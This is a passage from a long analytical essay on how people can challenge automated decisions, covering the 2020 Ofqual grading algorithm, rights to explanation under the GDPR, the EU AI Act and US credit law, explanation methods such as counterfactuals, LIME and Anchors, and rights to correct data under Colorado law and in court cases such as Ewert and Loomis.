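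Another argument came from data protection law, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Losing a university place is a significant effect, so the argument would have depended on the word "solely". Ofqual could point out that teachers had ranked every student, but a student could reply that the rankings were only an input. A formula then determined the grade, and nobody with the power to change an individual result reviewed it before the exam board issued it.

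The student's reply seems stronger for our class of 20, where the teachers ranked her first and predicted an A*, but the formula gave her an A. It is much weaker for a class of three, where the teachers' grades stood. Students at the same school, or the same student in two subjects, could therefore have had different rights. No court decided the question, because the government withdrew the model's lower grades before a case was heard. A similar dispute over International Baccalaureate grades reached Norway's data protection authority.

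### Scotland's wider appeals

Scotland published its results on 4 August, nine days before England. Its exam authority had lowered about 125,000 grades, roughly a quarter of the total, among 138,000 students. Appeals were free. Cuthbert quotes the authority's promise of "further, evidence-based consideration" if a school thought that a grade didn't fairly reflect a student's performance. A Scottish school could therefore have sent in the third-ranked student's work and argued that it deserved an A. Scotland also used a statistical adjustment, so England could have allowed this kind of evidence while still forecasting grades.

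Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, defended the lower grades partly by arguing that appeals would deal with individual unfairness. This defence relied heavily on the appeals process. Schools had ten days to submit appeals, while teachers were preparing to reopen after months of closure. If schools had disputed only a fifth of the reductions, examiners would have had 25,000 files to read in time for university admissions. Students whose schools were short of staff or had kept poor records would have fared worse, whatever the quality of their work. Ministers restored the teachers' grades on 11 August, before anyone could see how well the appeals worked.

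### The reversal and its costs

England followed on 17 August. Every student would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's, and the exam boards issued GCSE results on the same basis three days later. Like the "built-in appeal" that Singh and Castillo tested, this rule leans towards leniency. It tends to keep forecasts that are too high and replace those that are too low, so the grades are too generous on average even if both methods are unbiased, and the teachers' grades were biased.

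Ofqual acknowledged in its guidance of 26 August that students had, on average, received higher grades than they would most likely have achieved in exams. The teachers' A-level grades alone would have raised the share of A and A* grades by about half, and giving each student the higher of the teacher's and the model's grades could only raise it further. The speed of the reversal is good evidence that the public wouldn't accept the model's grades, but it isn't evidence that teachers were better forecasters, because students never sat the exams that would have tested this.

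Raising the grades disadvantaged some other people. The Economics Observatory notes that some courses had filled up before students got their higher grades, so those students might have to wait a year, leaving fewer places for applicants in 2021. The higher grades also became the new standard. In *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP*, Stacey (2020), the new head of Ofqual, wrote that it expected results in 2021 to look very similar to those of 2020. She called putting public confidence ahead of standards an unprecedented step. The government cancelled the 2021 exams as well, and teachers' assessments again determined the grades.

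### Appeals after the reversal

The reversal changed who made the forecast but left most of the appeal rules in place. A teacher's grade was still an estimate of how a student would have done in an exam. The guidance of 26 August ruled out appeals by students who disagreed with that estimate, so a student whose teachers had underrated her was no better placed than one whom the model had underrated. A school could not appeal on the ground that another school had taken a different approach, or that different teachers might have reached a different judgement. The school had to show that it had made a mistake, such as a clerical error or leaving out information that it had considered for other students.

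The official figures in *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020) therefore make the appeals process look better than it was. By November, exam boards had received 3,570 appeals and upheld about 80% of them, compared with just over half in 2019. But 3,295 of the appeals, or 92%, concerned errors that a school or college had made in its own submission. In these disputes about the record, the school could usually prove that it had sent the wrong grade. Appeals changed 4,650 grades out of about 6 million, less than one in a thousand. We can learn almost nothing from the success rate about students who thought the forecast itself was wrong, because the rules did not let them appeal on that ground.

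Ofqual knew before results day that the model would give some students the wrong grade, and its staff tried to find them. They looked for students at or near the top of their school's ranking whose GCSE results or predicted grades were far above those of their classmates, and whose calculated grade differed from their teachers' grade. Searching by GCSE results flagged 0.4% of entries, and searching by predicted grades flagged 0.3%. Only about 700 entries appeared on both lists, less than a third of the 2,272 that the second method found. Neither list reliably identified the students who deserved a higher grade.

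In one class of 20, the teachers had predicted an A* for the top student, no As, 6 Bs and 10 Cs. The model's grades for the class as a whole were almost the same, but it gave this student an A. Since the teachers had not been generous to anyone else, Ofqual thought that she had probably lost out. In a class of 37, the top student fell from a predicted A* to a C. The teachers' predictions for that class were more than a grade too high on average, according to the model, so some reduction was probably right, but nobody could say how much.

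Ofqual also described two students whose data would be identical. Both have excellent GCSE results, rank first in their class and have teachers who predict a grade that nobody at the school has achieved before. One would have got that grade in the exam and the other would have fallen just short, but no statistical check can tell them apart. In *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020), Ofqual called it essential to have a process after results day in which schools could bring evidence about the individual student. It added that nobody used this process because the reversal came first, although the official figures include 110 appeals that cited an exceptional factor at the school.

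An appeal of this kind could establish whether the student's essays, tests and mock exams were of A* standard, a question examiners answer every summer, but not what she would have got in the exam.

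## The right to an explanation

Ofqual published its grading formulas on results day in 2020, so a patient student could work out how the model had reached her grade, although she couldn't appeal it. Borrowers who are refused a loan usually can't see the formula. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have responded by giving people rights to an explanation, largely in the hope that people who understand a decision can challenge it, but whether they can depends on what the explanation includes.

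### Explanation, justification, recourse and contestation

An explanation is information about how or why a decision-maker reached a decision. People want explanations for different purposes, and an explanation that serves one purpose well may be useless for another. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (August 2026), the philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote distinguish the purposes of justification, recourse and contestation.

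A justification shows that the lender is entitled to use the model at all. It might include evidence that the model's forecasts are accurate and fair across groups, and that its target is sensible. Because this evidence concerns everyone the model scores, Huang and Grote put the burden of producing it on the lender and its experts. Our applicant can't be expected to test a credit model herself.

Recourse means telling a rejected loan applicant what to change. Suppose the lender writes, "You would have been approved with £5,000 more in income." If she finds a better-paid job, she can apply again with some confidence. Even as advice, though, this can mislead her, because changing one thing may change others. A new job would reset her years with the same employer to zero, and if the model counts those years in her favour, her score could get worse.

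To contest the refusal, she has to argue that it was wrong on the day the lender made it, and the sentence about £5,000 doesn't help her do that. She didn't have the extra £5,000. A sound model would produce the same sentence if people who earn £28,400 default less often than people who earn £23,400, and a badly flawed model could produce it too.

Recourse and contestation also assume different relations between the parties. A person seeking recourse expects honest guidance from the lender, while a person contesting a decision is looking for a mistake that the lender may prefer to hide. Huang and Grote add that evidence can be strong enough to make a decision-maker reconsider a decision but too weak to reverse it. They require only enough evidence for reconsideration when they judge whether an explanation supports an appeal, which makes their largely negative findings more striking.

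### The €10 phone contract

The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit rating company Dun & Bradstreet. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company owed her more information. The city council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

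CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value the company had given her for each factor;
- the exact ranges within which different data earn the same value, such as the limits of an age band.

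The expert also wanted the company to list the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check its answers. With all this information, CK could have recomputed her own score, as a defendant can with the PSA.

The Viennese judges asked the EU's highest court whether the GDPR required so much. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it reached. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. It can't excuse itself by saying that the system is complicated. But the Court didn't think that a formula or a description of every step of the calculation would meet this duty, because neither is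 concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if CK's data had been different.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret, and an Austrian statute generally denied access to personal data where access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or to a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. This protects the company's investment in its model without letting the company decide what stays secret. The drawback is that the person may never see the material, and an official who does see it may not know enough about her life to notice what is wrong.

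The judges said that the main point of the right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, but the explanation they gave as an example is of the £5,000 kind, which is much better suited to recourse. The expert's list would be far more useful for an appeal. If the company had put CK in the wrong age band, the list would have shown it, although she might have needed help to read it. The judges said that a formula alone is not enough, but they did not bar courts from ordering one. They also noted that a different part of Article 15 lets people check whether the data about them are correct, and they required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the good score it sent CK differed from the assessment that lost her the contract.

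Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more broadly than the court did. They argue that a right to an explanation should cover any evidence that helps a person understand the decision, including what other equally good models would have predicted about her. British courts may take account of the judgment but don't have to follow it, since the United Kingdom has left the EU.

The right in Article 15(1)(h) accompanies Article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender may argue that the right doesn't apply where an employee made the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to cover more decisions. It applies when a person or organisation makes a decision using output from a system the Act classes as high-risk, such as one for credit scoring or assessing eligibility for public benefits. Anyone significantly harmed by such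 a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless EU law already provides that right elsewhere. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. Anyone who wants to use Article 86 should check whether a postponement affects the system in question.

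### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a consumer must state its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough, so a letter that mentioned only the 24% and the 20% cut-off would break the rules.

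Regulation B's official commentary describes how a lender can use a scorecard to identify its reasons for a denial, by comparing the applicant's points for each input with the average points of people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for the age of her oldest account, 22 for income and 40 for years in her job, where people who just passed average 34, 30 and 31. She falls 24 points short on the account and 8 short on income, so the lender lists those two factors, in that order. It needn't say how either factor counted against her, or by how much. The commentary also requires the lender to disclose the true reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

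The letter would help our applicant look for errors in her credit records. For example, the reason "age of oldest account" could lead her to notice that the credit-reporting company missed an older account. If the records are right, she would learn which facts lowered her score, but that wouldn't help her show that 24% is the wrong number.

Machine-learning models make it harder to say which factors mattered most. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, warned in guidance that a lender can't excuse itself because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), lenders using complex models can't simply tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample forms if it isn't the real reason.

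The CFPB has since withdrawn both documents. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* gives 12 May 2025 as the date it withdrew the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the circular on sample forms among the withdrawn documents. A refused applicant in 2026 is still entitled to specific and accurate reasons, however complex the lender's model is, because the duty to give them comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) advises consumers' lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

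Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose that they used AI and to show customers the data behind a refusal, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

### Three ways to explain the same refusal

Some methods explain a model's output without looking inside the model, by running it on altered versions of a person's file and comparing the outputs. Counterfactual explanations, LIME and Anchors are among the best known, and they would explain our applicant's refusal differently. Suppose that her file is correct and that the model uses only her income, the age of her oldest account and the amount she wants to borrow.

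A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. A program might alter one input at a time until the forecast falls to 20%, and find that either £5,000 more in income or an account two years older would be enough. To compare the two changes, it usually divides each by how much that input varies among applicants. If incomes typically vary by £12,500 and account ages by four years, the income change is 0.4 units and the account change is 0.5, so the program reports the income change. Both explanations are true, and a different way of measuring the changes could have led the program to report the account age instead.

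LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, estimates how much each input matters for people like her. It invents perhaps several thousand applicants by randomly altering her inputs a little, and asks the model to score each one. It then fits a simple linear formula to the scores:

$$g(x) = w_0 + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3,$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the inputs and each weight $w$ is the effect of one of them. For our applicant, LIME might report that each extra £1,000 of income lowers the forecast by 0.8 percentage points and each extra year of credit history lowers it by 2 points. It might also report that each extra £1,000 she asks to borrow lowers it by half a point, which looks wrong.

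Anchors looks for a short list of conditions that almost guarantees the decision. It adds conditions one at a time, each true of the applicant, and generates other applicants who meet them. It stops when the model nearly always makes the same decision about them as it did about the real applicant. It might find that the model refuses 97% of generated applicants whose oldest account is at most three years old and who earn under £28,000, however much they want to borrow.

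All three statements describe the model accurately. None of them compares its forecast with what borrowers went on to do, so an applicant who wants to use them on appeal has to supply her own standard, usually common sense. She might say that nearly identical people should get the same decision, or that asking for more money shouldn't make a person a safer borrower.

### An error somewhere nearby

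Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on most of the records in a standard dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, then explained its refusals. The model refused one man who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved him if he had asked for 1,382. He seems to have good grounds for complaint, because almost nobody thinks a lender should refuse the smaller loan and grant the larger one.

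They argue that the complaint proves less than it seems to. If the two applications deserve the same decision, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the applicant can't tell from the explanation which one. The lender may have refused a loan it should have granted, or it may be willing to grant the larger loan when it should refuse both.

They back this up with an invented model in which the truth is known. Each applicant has a single measure of financial health, $x$, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the person's real chance of repaying. The lender wants to approve people whose chance is at least 50%, but its model estimates the chance as

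$$\hat{p}(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x < 0.5, \\ 2 - 2x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model therefore approves people between about 0.25 and 0.75. The lender refuses an applicant at 0.20 because the model estimates her chance of repaying at 40%. The counterfactual explanation is that she would have been approved with a figure just above 0.25. She objects that someone at 0.26 is hardly different from her, and she is right that the model has gone wrong. But its mistake is approving the person at 0.26, who has only a 26% chance of repaying. If the lender corrected the model, both applicants would be refused.

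The same model shows the limits of LIME. At 0.60, the estimate is 80% and falls as the applicant's finances improve, so in LIME's explanation better finances count against her. The model is inaccurate, because the real chance is 60%, but both figures are above 50%, so the decision to approve her is correct. A refusal can also be correct when the forecast is inaccurate, for example if a lender with a 20% cut-off forecasts a 24% risk of default and the real risk is 30%.

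For LIME, the proof that there is an error at all depends on how well the simple formula fits. Suppose an input can only help an applicant in reality, but LIME gives it a harmful weight $w_k$. A line that falls can't match a relationship that never falls, and the best such a relationship can do is stay flat. The average squared gap between them must then be at least as large as the variation that the suspicious weight produces. If the simple formula misses the model by less than this,

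$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x) - \hat{p}(x))^2\big] < \operatorname{Var}(w_k x_k),$$

the model can't be accurate for everyone near her. If the formula fits worse than this, the odd weight may only reflect LIME's rough approximation of the model.

Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, but their argument there is weaker. They imagine that some fact, such as ten years in the same job, is sufficient grounds for approval. An anchor shows that the model refuses 97% of people with short credit histories and modest incomes. If 10% of those people have spent ten years in the same job, the model must be wrongly refusing at least 7% of the group. This alone doesn't show that our applicant's refusal was wrong. But if she has also spent ten years in the same job, and this really is sufficient, the lender should have approved her too. The counterexample meant to rule this out works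 only because the sufficient fact isn't true of the person in it. The applicant's difficulty is establishing that any fact is sufficient. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that many people would consider a high salary sufficient, although heavy debts can outweigh one. If she could establish that a fact was sufficient, she wouldn't need the anchor, since the refusal letter would be enough.

The common-sense rules can also be wrong. More income needn't always mean less risk, because very high incomes may go with irregular self-employment. The rule that similar people deserve the same decision fails at every cut-off, since even a perfect model with a 20% risk limit must approve someone at 19.9% and refuse someone at 20.1%. When a tiny change would have reversed a refusal, the usual reason is probably that the person was close to the limit. The German example is more suspicious because the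 change went in the wrong direction.

That example also came from a deliberately bad model. The researchers let it grow until it fitted accidental patterns in the data, and it was right about 68% of the people it hadn't seen. Since 70% of the applicants were good risks, approving everyone would have been more accurate. A competent lender's model should produce fewer such absurdities. But nearly all good models make mistakes somewhere too, so proof of a mistake in a similar case is weak evidence that a particular refusal was wrong.

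### Faults that counterfactuals miss

Huang and Grote start instead with things that can go wrong in a decision and ask whether a counterfactual explanation would reveal them.

Telling people what would have changed a decision is a poor way to find errors in the record. In one example from the literature, a bank's system refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for the applicant. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can see that hers already is. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, and she would start saving. She finds the error only if the explanation happens to mention the wrong input, whereas seeing the bank's record would reveal it every time.

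Counterfactuals are a little more useful when the record is right but the model's pattern doesn't fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that forecasts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a vegan patient and would have forecast a low risk if he ate meat. The pattern is sensible, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron causes fatigue. This patient, however, has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can learn from the explanation which pattern the model applied to him and reply that it doesn't hold in his case, but only if he knows about iron, anaemia and his own condition, which is a lot to expect of someone reading a letter. Our applicant, who has paid rent for nine years, can respond in the same way. If the lender says that an older account would have been enough, she can answer that a short credit history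 suggests inexperience with regular payments, and use her rent record as evidence that she has plenty of experience.

Some faults don't show up in a counterfactual. If the lender defined default badly, or set the cut-off at 20% using a mistaken estimate of its losses, every counterfactual about the £5,000 would still be true.

The decision-maker also chooses which counterfactual to send. Huang and Grote discuss a worry that other philosophers call explanation hacking, in which a company picks true explanations that suit its interests. A lender that doesn't want to discuss its cut-off, its data or its use of postcodes can give applicants only true explanations about income. Letting applicants test changes they choose on the model would reduce this danger.

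### Unlawful and absurd grounds

Defenders of explanations can accept all this and reply that many appeals don't have to show that the forecast was wrong. The law forbids some grounds for a decision even when they make forecasts more accurate. If a person learns that an employer would have interviewed him had he been white, he has strong evidence against the decision, whether or not he would have been good at the job. The Finnish man whom Svea Ekonomi refused had such evidence, since he would have got the credit as a woman or a Swedish speaker. He won without anyone having to show that he would have repaid.

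This reply is correct. An explanation comes closest to being enough when it shows that the outcome depended on something the decision-maker wasn't allowed to use, because that is sufficient to condemn the decision. Huang and Grote argue that this holds even if a smaller change to something else would also have altered the outcome. An applicant who would have got an interview with another year of experience can still object that he would have got one if he were white.

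People are rarely told that a different race, sex or age would have changed the decision. Programs that generate counterfactuals for recourse look for changes a person can make, which excludes these traits. Their explanations therefore tend to leave out the facts most useful on appeal. Checking whether protected traits affected a decision takes many tests, because a model might favour white men without favouring white applicants or men in general. With six protected traits, each with two possible values, there are 63 combinations of changes to try.

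Often the forbidden trait isn't an input. American lenders may not use race, so changing a person's race in the file would change nothing, even if the model relied on postcodes that closely track it. An explanation that mentions the postcode then shows only that the postcode mattered. Borrowers could once argue instead that a neutral-looking input harmed one group more without good reason. The new version of Regulation B, in force since 21 July 2026, removes this "effects test", according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that the test had been in the rules since 1977 and that courts and Congress had consistently supported it. Federal officials still worry about such inputs. The Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair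 lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If so, the record our applicant wants the lender to consider could work against other people.

Sometimes a person needs more context to show that the ground was unlawful. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American whose applications for low-skill service jobs failed because of a personality test. A counterfactual could confirm that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that he did badly on the test because of his bipolar disorder and that the disorder had little bearing on the work. Reports from his earlier jobs supported the second point. Another applicant with the same test result and the same explanation might have no such reports.

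Absurd grounds are a harder case because the law doesn't list them. In *On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions*, Bayamlıoğlu (2018) argues that people should focus less on a model's internal workings and more on the rules it amounts to. They can ask whether an input is a fair basis for the inference drawn from it, and whether the score justifies the consequence. His examples include a health insurer that treats a search for deep fryers as evidence that someone eats fried food, and a credit score that counts the length of a person's social media screen name. A person needs an explanation to raise either objection, since few people would guess that a screen name mattered.

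An absurd ground is a good reason to review a decision but poor evidence that the applicant should be approved, because a ground can look absurd and still forecast well. A lender might show that people with long screen names have defaulted more often over many years, and under American law lenders are expected to disclose such a reason even if its relevance isn't clear to the applicant. The applicant's objection is then a moral one about what lenders should be allowed to consider, and it needs a regulator or a court that will hear it. If the pattern turns out to be an accident of the data, as it probably was for the man who should have asked to borrow more, the lender has a reason to repair the model and score the applicant again.

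Someone who proves that a lender refused them on an unlawful ground may still not get the loan. Suppose a man and a woman have identical files and the model, which uses sex as an input, scores him at 24% and her at 18%. He can show that the lender refused him because he is a man. The lender then rebuilds the model without sex, and it scores both at 21%. The man may be entitled to compensation for the first refusal, but the lender can refuse him again, and it will now refuse the woman too.

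## Correcting the record and getting evidence

Applicants who see the reasons for a refusal sometimes find that the lender had the wrong facts. Suppose an applicant's refusal letter mentions missed payments, although she has never missed one. She asks for her file and finds an overdue debt that belongs to another woman with the same name. She can prove that the debt isn't hers without arguing about whether she would repay the loan, which makes this the easiest kind of appeal against a forecast.

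### Correcting an input

Whether the error decided her case depends on how much the entry raised her forecast. A 24% chance of default means odds of 24 to 76, or about 0.316, and the 20% cut-off means odds of 0.25. Removing the entry reverses the refusal only if the entry multiplied her odds by at least 0.316 ÷ 0.25, or about 1.26. If the model multiplies the odds by 1.8 for a debt this late, her odds without the entry are 0.175 and her forecast is 15%, so the lender should approve her. If the false entry had been a small phone bill that multiplied her odds by only 1.1, the corrected forecast would be 22% and the lender would still refuse her.

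A person refused credit while her file wrongly listed a debt can't work out whether the error changed the decision, because only the lender knows how much the debt counted. She needs the entry corrected and the model run again, often by different organisations. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute an entry with the credit-reporting company, which must investigate for free, normally within 30 days, and delete or correct anything it can't verify. But the Act doesn't oblige a lender to reopen a refusal. She has to apply again, with a better chance if her dispute succeeded, though that success doesn't establish that the refusal was wrong.

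Most corrections probably wouldn't change a decision. In a 2012 study, the Federal Trade Commission helped about 1,000 Americans check and dispute their credit reports. About 21% got a correction to at least one report, 13% saw their score change, and 5% moved into a better risk tier. So roughly a quarter of the people who got a correction saw a change large enough to matter much to a lender. Still, 5% is a lot of people when nearly every American adult has a credit file.

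The line between a wrong input and a wrong forecast isn't always clear, because some inputs are guesses. A lender that doesn't ask about income may estimate it from an applicant's address and spending. If the lender estimates £19,000 and her payslips show £25,200, the estimate is wrong about a present fact, and she can prove the error as easily as she can disprove the debt. If the file also rates her "likely to move house within a year", that entry is a forecast, as hard for her to disprove as the 24%.

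### Colorado's line between data and scores

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in which software materially influenced the outcome. It applies to lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits, but not to bail. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), and it replaces an earlier AI law that never took effect. In May the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a legal challenge by the company x.AI might delay the law. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date.

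Under this law, a person who receives an adverse decision can ask how to obtain the personal data behind it and how to correct anything "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate". She can also ask for human review, where commercially reasonable. But she can't use the correction right to change "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If our applicant's lender operated in Colorado, she could have the £3,000 debt removed, but she couldn't demand that the lender lower the 24% figure.

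This exclusion is reasonable up to a point, because a person who could correct a score directly would be writing her own forecast, and no document establishes what the number should be. The exclusion does little harm when the score is wrong because of an incorrect input, as long as the lender has to recalculate it once the input is corrected. The statute doesn't explicitly state that duty, so a lot depends on the attorney general's rules.

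The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) lets a person who corrects her data also have the decision reconsidered. The lender must repeat the process with the corrected data, send her the result and, where possible, suspend the adverse decision in the meantime. If the lender got an entry from someone else and has no documents to support it, the person's own statement that it is wrong is enough to prove the error. Our applicant might therefore not need to show that the debt belongs to her namesake.

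The department's October revision of the draft still treated a person's score as personal data that she can see on request but can't correct. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Crenshaw wants lenders to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, because people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. One score reveals very little. Our applicant would learn that her combination of facts produced 24%, but not how much weight each fact carried. The risk becomes real only when somebody collects many scores for different sets of facts.

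Crenshaw has a stronger point about records that other companies hold. If the lender doesn't have the relevant data, the October draft gives it fifteen days to list every third party that does, what each one holds and how to contact it. A lender that buys data from a broker, which bought it from other brokers, may not know the whole chain. But if the lender can't trace the debt entry, the applicant can't either, and the false entry may reappear in her file the next time the broker sends an update.

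The August draft includes a case in which every entry is true but the record misleads. A property company uses a model to forecast whether tenants will pay their rent, and declines to renew one woman's lease. Her file lists several breaches of her rental agreement but omits that an investigation cleared her of some of them. Running the model again wouldn't help, because it has no input for the result of an investigation. The draft therefore has a human reviewer read the evidence she supplies. In a second version of the case, the tenant has no breaches, has always paid in full and on time, and finds nothing to correct. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and audits the system. If the audit finds a fault, the company must either repair the system and run it again or reassess her evidence. If the audit finds none, her right to correct data gives her no further remedy.

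Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so our applicant couldn't sue under it if a lender ignored her correction. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature assumed that implementing the law would take 0.4 of an additional full-time post in the first year, and set aside $46,190. With so little staff time added, the right will probably help people mostly where companies comply voluntarily.

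California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they let a person learn what output the system produced about her and how the business used it. The rules don't mention correction, although California's general privacy law includes a right to correct data. The automated-decision rules apply only where software substantially replaces human judgement, so they wouldn't cover a lender that has an employee properly consider each score.

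### Whether a forecast can be inaccurate in law

European law has no equivalent of Colorado's exclusion. Article 16 of the GDPR lets people correct inaccurate personal data and complete incomplete data. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said this right covers a person's score as well as the data used to calculate it. But they gave the example of a clinic whose computer places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. Even if he never develops the disease, they noted, the classification could still be statistically correct, so he can't have it deleted on that ground. He can add a statement to his record, for instance with the results of a more detailed test.

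Our applicant could use this to add her rent record to the file alongside the 24%, but that would help only if a person reads the file.

In *Nowak* (2017), which concerned an Irish accountancy exam, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a candidate's answers are personal data, but that he can't use the right of correction to change wrong answers afterwards. Accuracy depends on the record's purpose, and an exam script is meant to show what the candidate knew on the day, mistakes included. The script would be inaccurate if someone had mixed it up with another candidate's, and an examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they misreported what the examiner thought. A lender could argue by analogy that a 24% score is accurate as long as the model produced it.

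Norway's data protection authority took a more demanding view in 2020. The International Baccalaureate, an international school diploma, had cancelled its exams and calculated grades partly from the past results of each student's school. On 7 August the authority gave notice that it intended to order new grades. It argued that a grade is meant to describe an individual's academic level, so a grade that depends on the results of earlier students at the school is unfair and inaccurate. Ten days later, the organisation that runs the diploma raised many grades where students' coursework had earned a higher one. No court had considered the authority's argument by then, so the notice shows how a regulator might apply the accuracy rule to a forecast but is weak authority for anyone else.

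The argument depends heavily on what a grade is supposed to be. People read a grade as a report of what a student has achieved, so a forecast presented as a grade can mislead them even if its average error is small. A lender's score is presented only as an estimate of risk, so the same reasoning wouldn't show that the 24% is inaccurate. It might apply if the lender recorded our applicant as a "bad payer" because of the score.

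The Supreme Court of Canada went furthest in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, objected to five tests that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed the tests mainly on non-Indigenous people. Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The service replied that this duty covered only the facts in a prisoner's file, and that it had recorded his test results accurately.

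The majority rejected this narrow reading. Since the service relied on what the tests implied about prisoners, it had to take reasonable steps to check that the tests worked for Indigenous prisoners. It had known of concerns since 2000 but had not done the research. Ewert didn't have to prove that his scores were too high. He couldn't have done so, because the service was the party in a position to study the question. He won a declaration that the service had broken its duty, but he lost his constitutional claims, and the Court didn't order anyone to change his scores.

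The *Ewert* argument is the most useful of these for a person whose file contains no errors, because it concerns whether a forecast deserves trust for people like her. It depends on what the decision-maker checked, which is a matter of record. But it rests on an unusually broad duty in a statute about prisons, and in most countries private lenders owe applicants no duty that explicit. None of these authorities accepted that a forecast is inaccurate simply because the person would have acted otherwise.

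### What an appellant needs to see

Our applicant's own file lets her check the inputs. To do more, she needs evidence that the lender holds.

A refused loan applicant needs to know both her score and the cut-off so she can judge how strong her evidence has to be. Some refusals also involve an automatic bar, and she needs to know about it because a better forecast would not get her past it. Colorado's August draft requires the lender to disclose any such bar.

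She also needs evidence of how well the model has worked for people like her, which the Canadian prison service lacked. Suppose the lender has approved 500 borrowers with histories as short as hers and an average forecast of 16%, so it would expect about 80 defaults. If only 50 defaulted, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would usually move the number by no more than about 16 in either direction. The model seems to overestimate the risk of people with short histories. If it overestimates hers in the same proportion, her real risk is about 15%. The lender can object that those 500 people all scored below the cut-off and so may differ from her, but it would have to defend that specific objection.

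The remaining kind of evidence is comparable cases. If managers made exceptions for 30 of the last 200 applicants who scored between 21% and 25%, most of them long-term tenants, she could ask why nobody made an exception for her. The lender would have to remove names and other identifying details, which is harder in a small town or a small group. A single favourable case wouldn't prove much, since the manager may have known something about that applicant that isn't in the file.

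People who sue can sometimes force an organisation to produce this evidence, but a lawsuit costs far more than most refused loans are worth. Courts have also disagreed about how much evidence a person needs.

### Secret methods in court

Eric Loomis argued in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that the secrecy of the company that made COMPAS, the tool used to score him, violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. Wisconsin's supreme court rejected his challenge, reasoning that his report listed the questions and answers behind the score, so he could check whether the answers were true. The state had not yet completed a study of whether the tool worked on Wisconsin's population.

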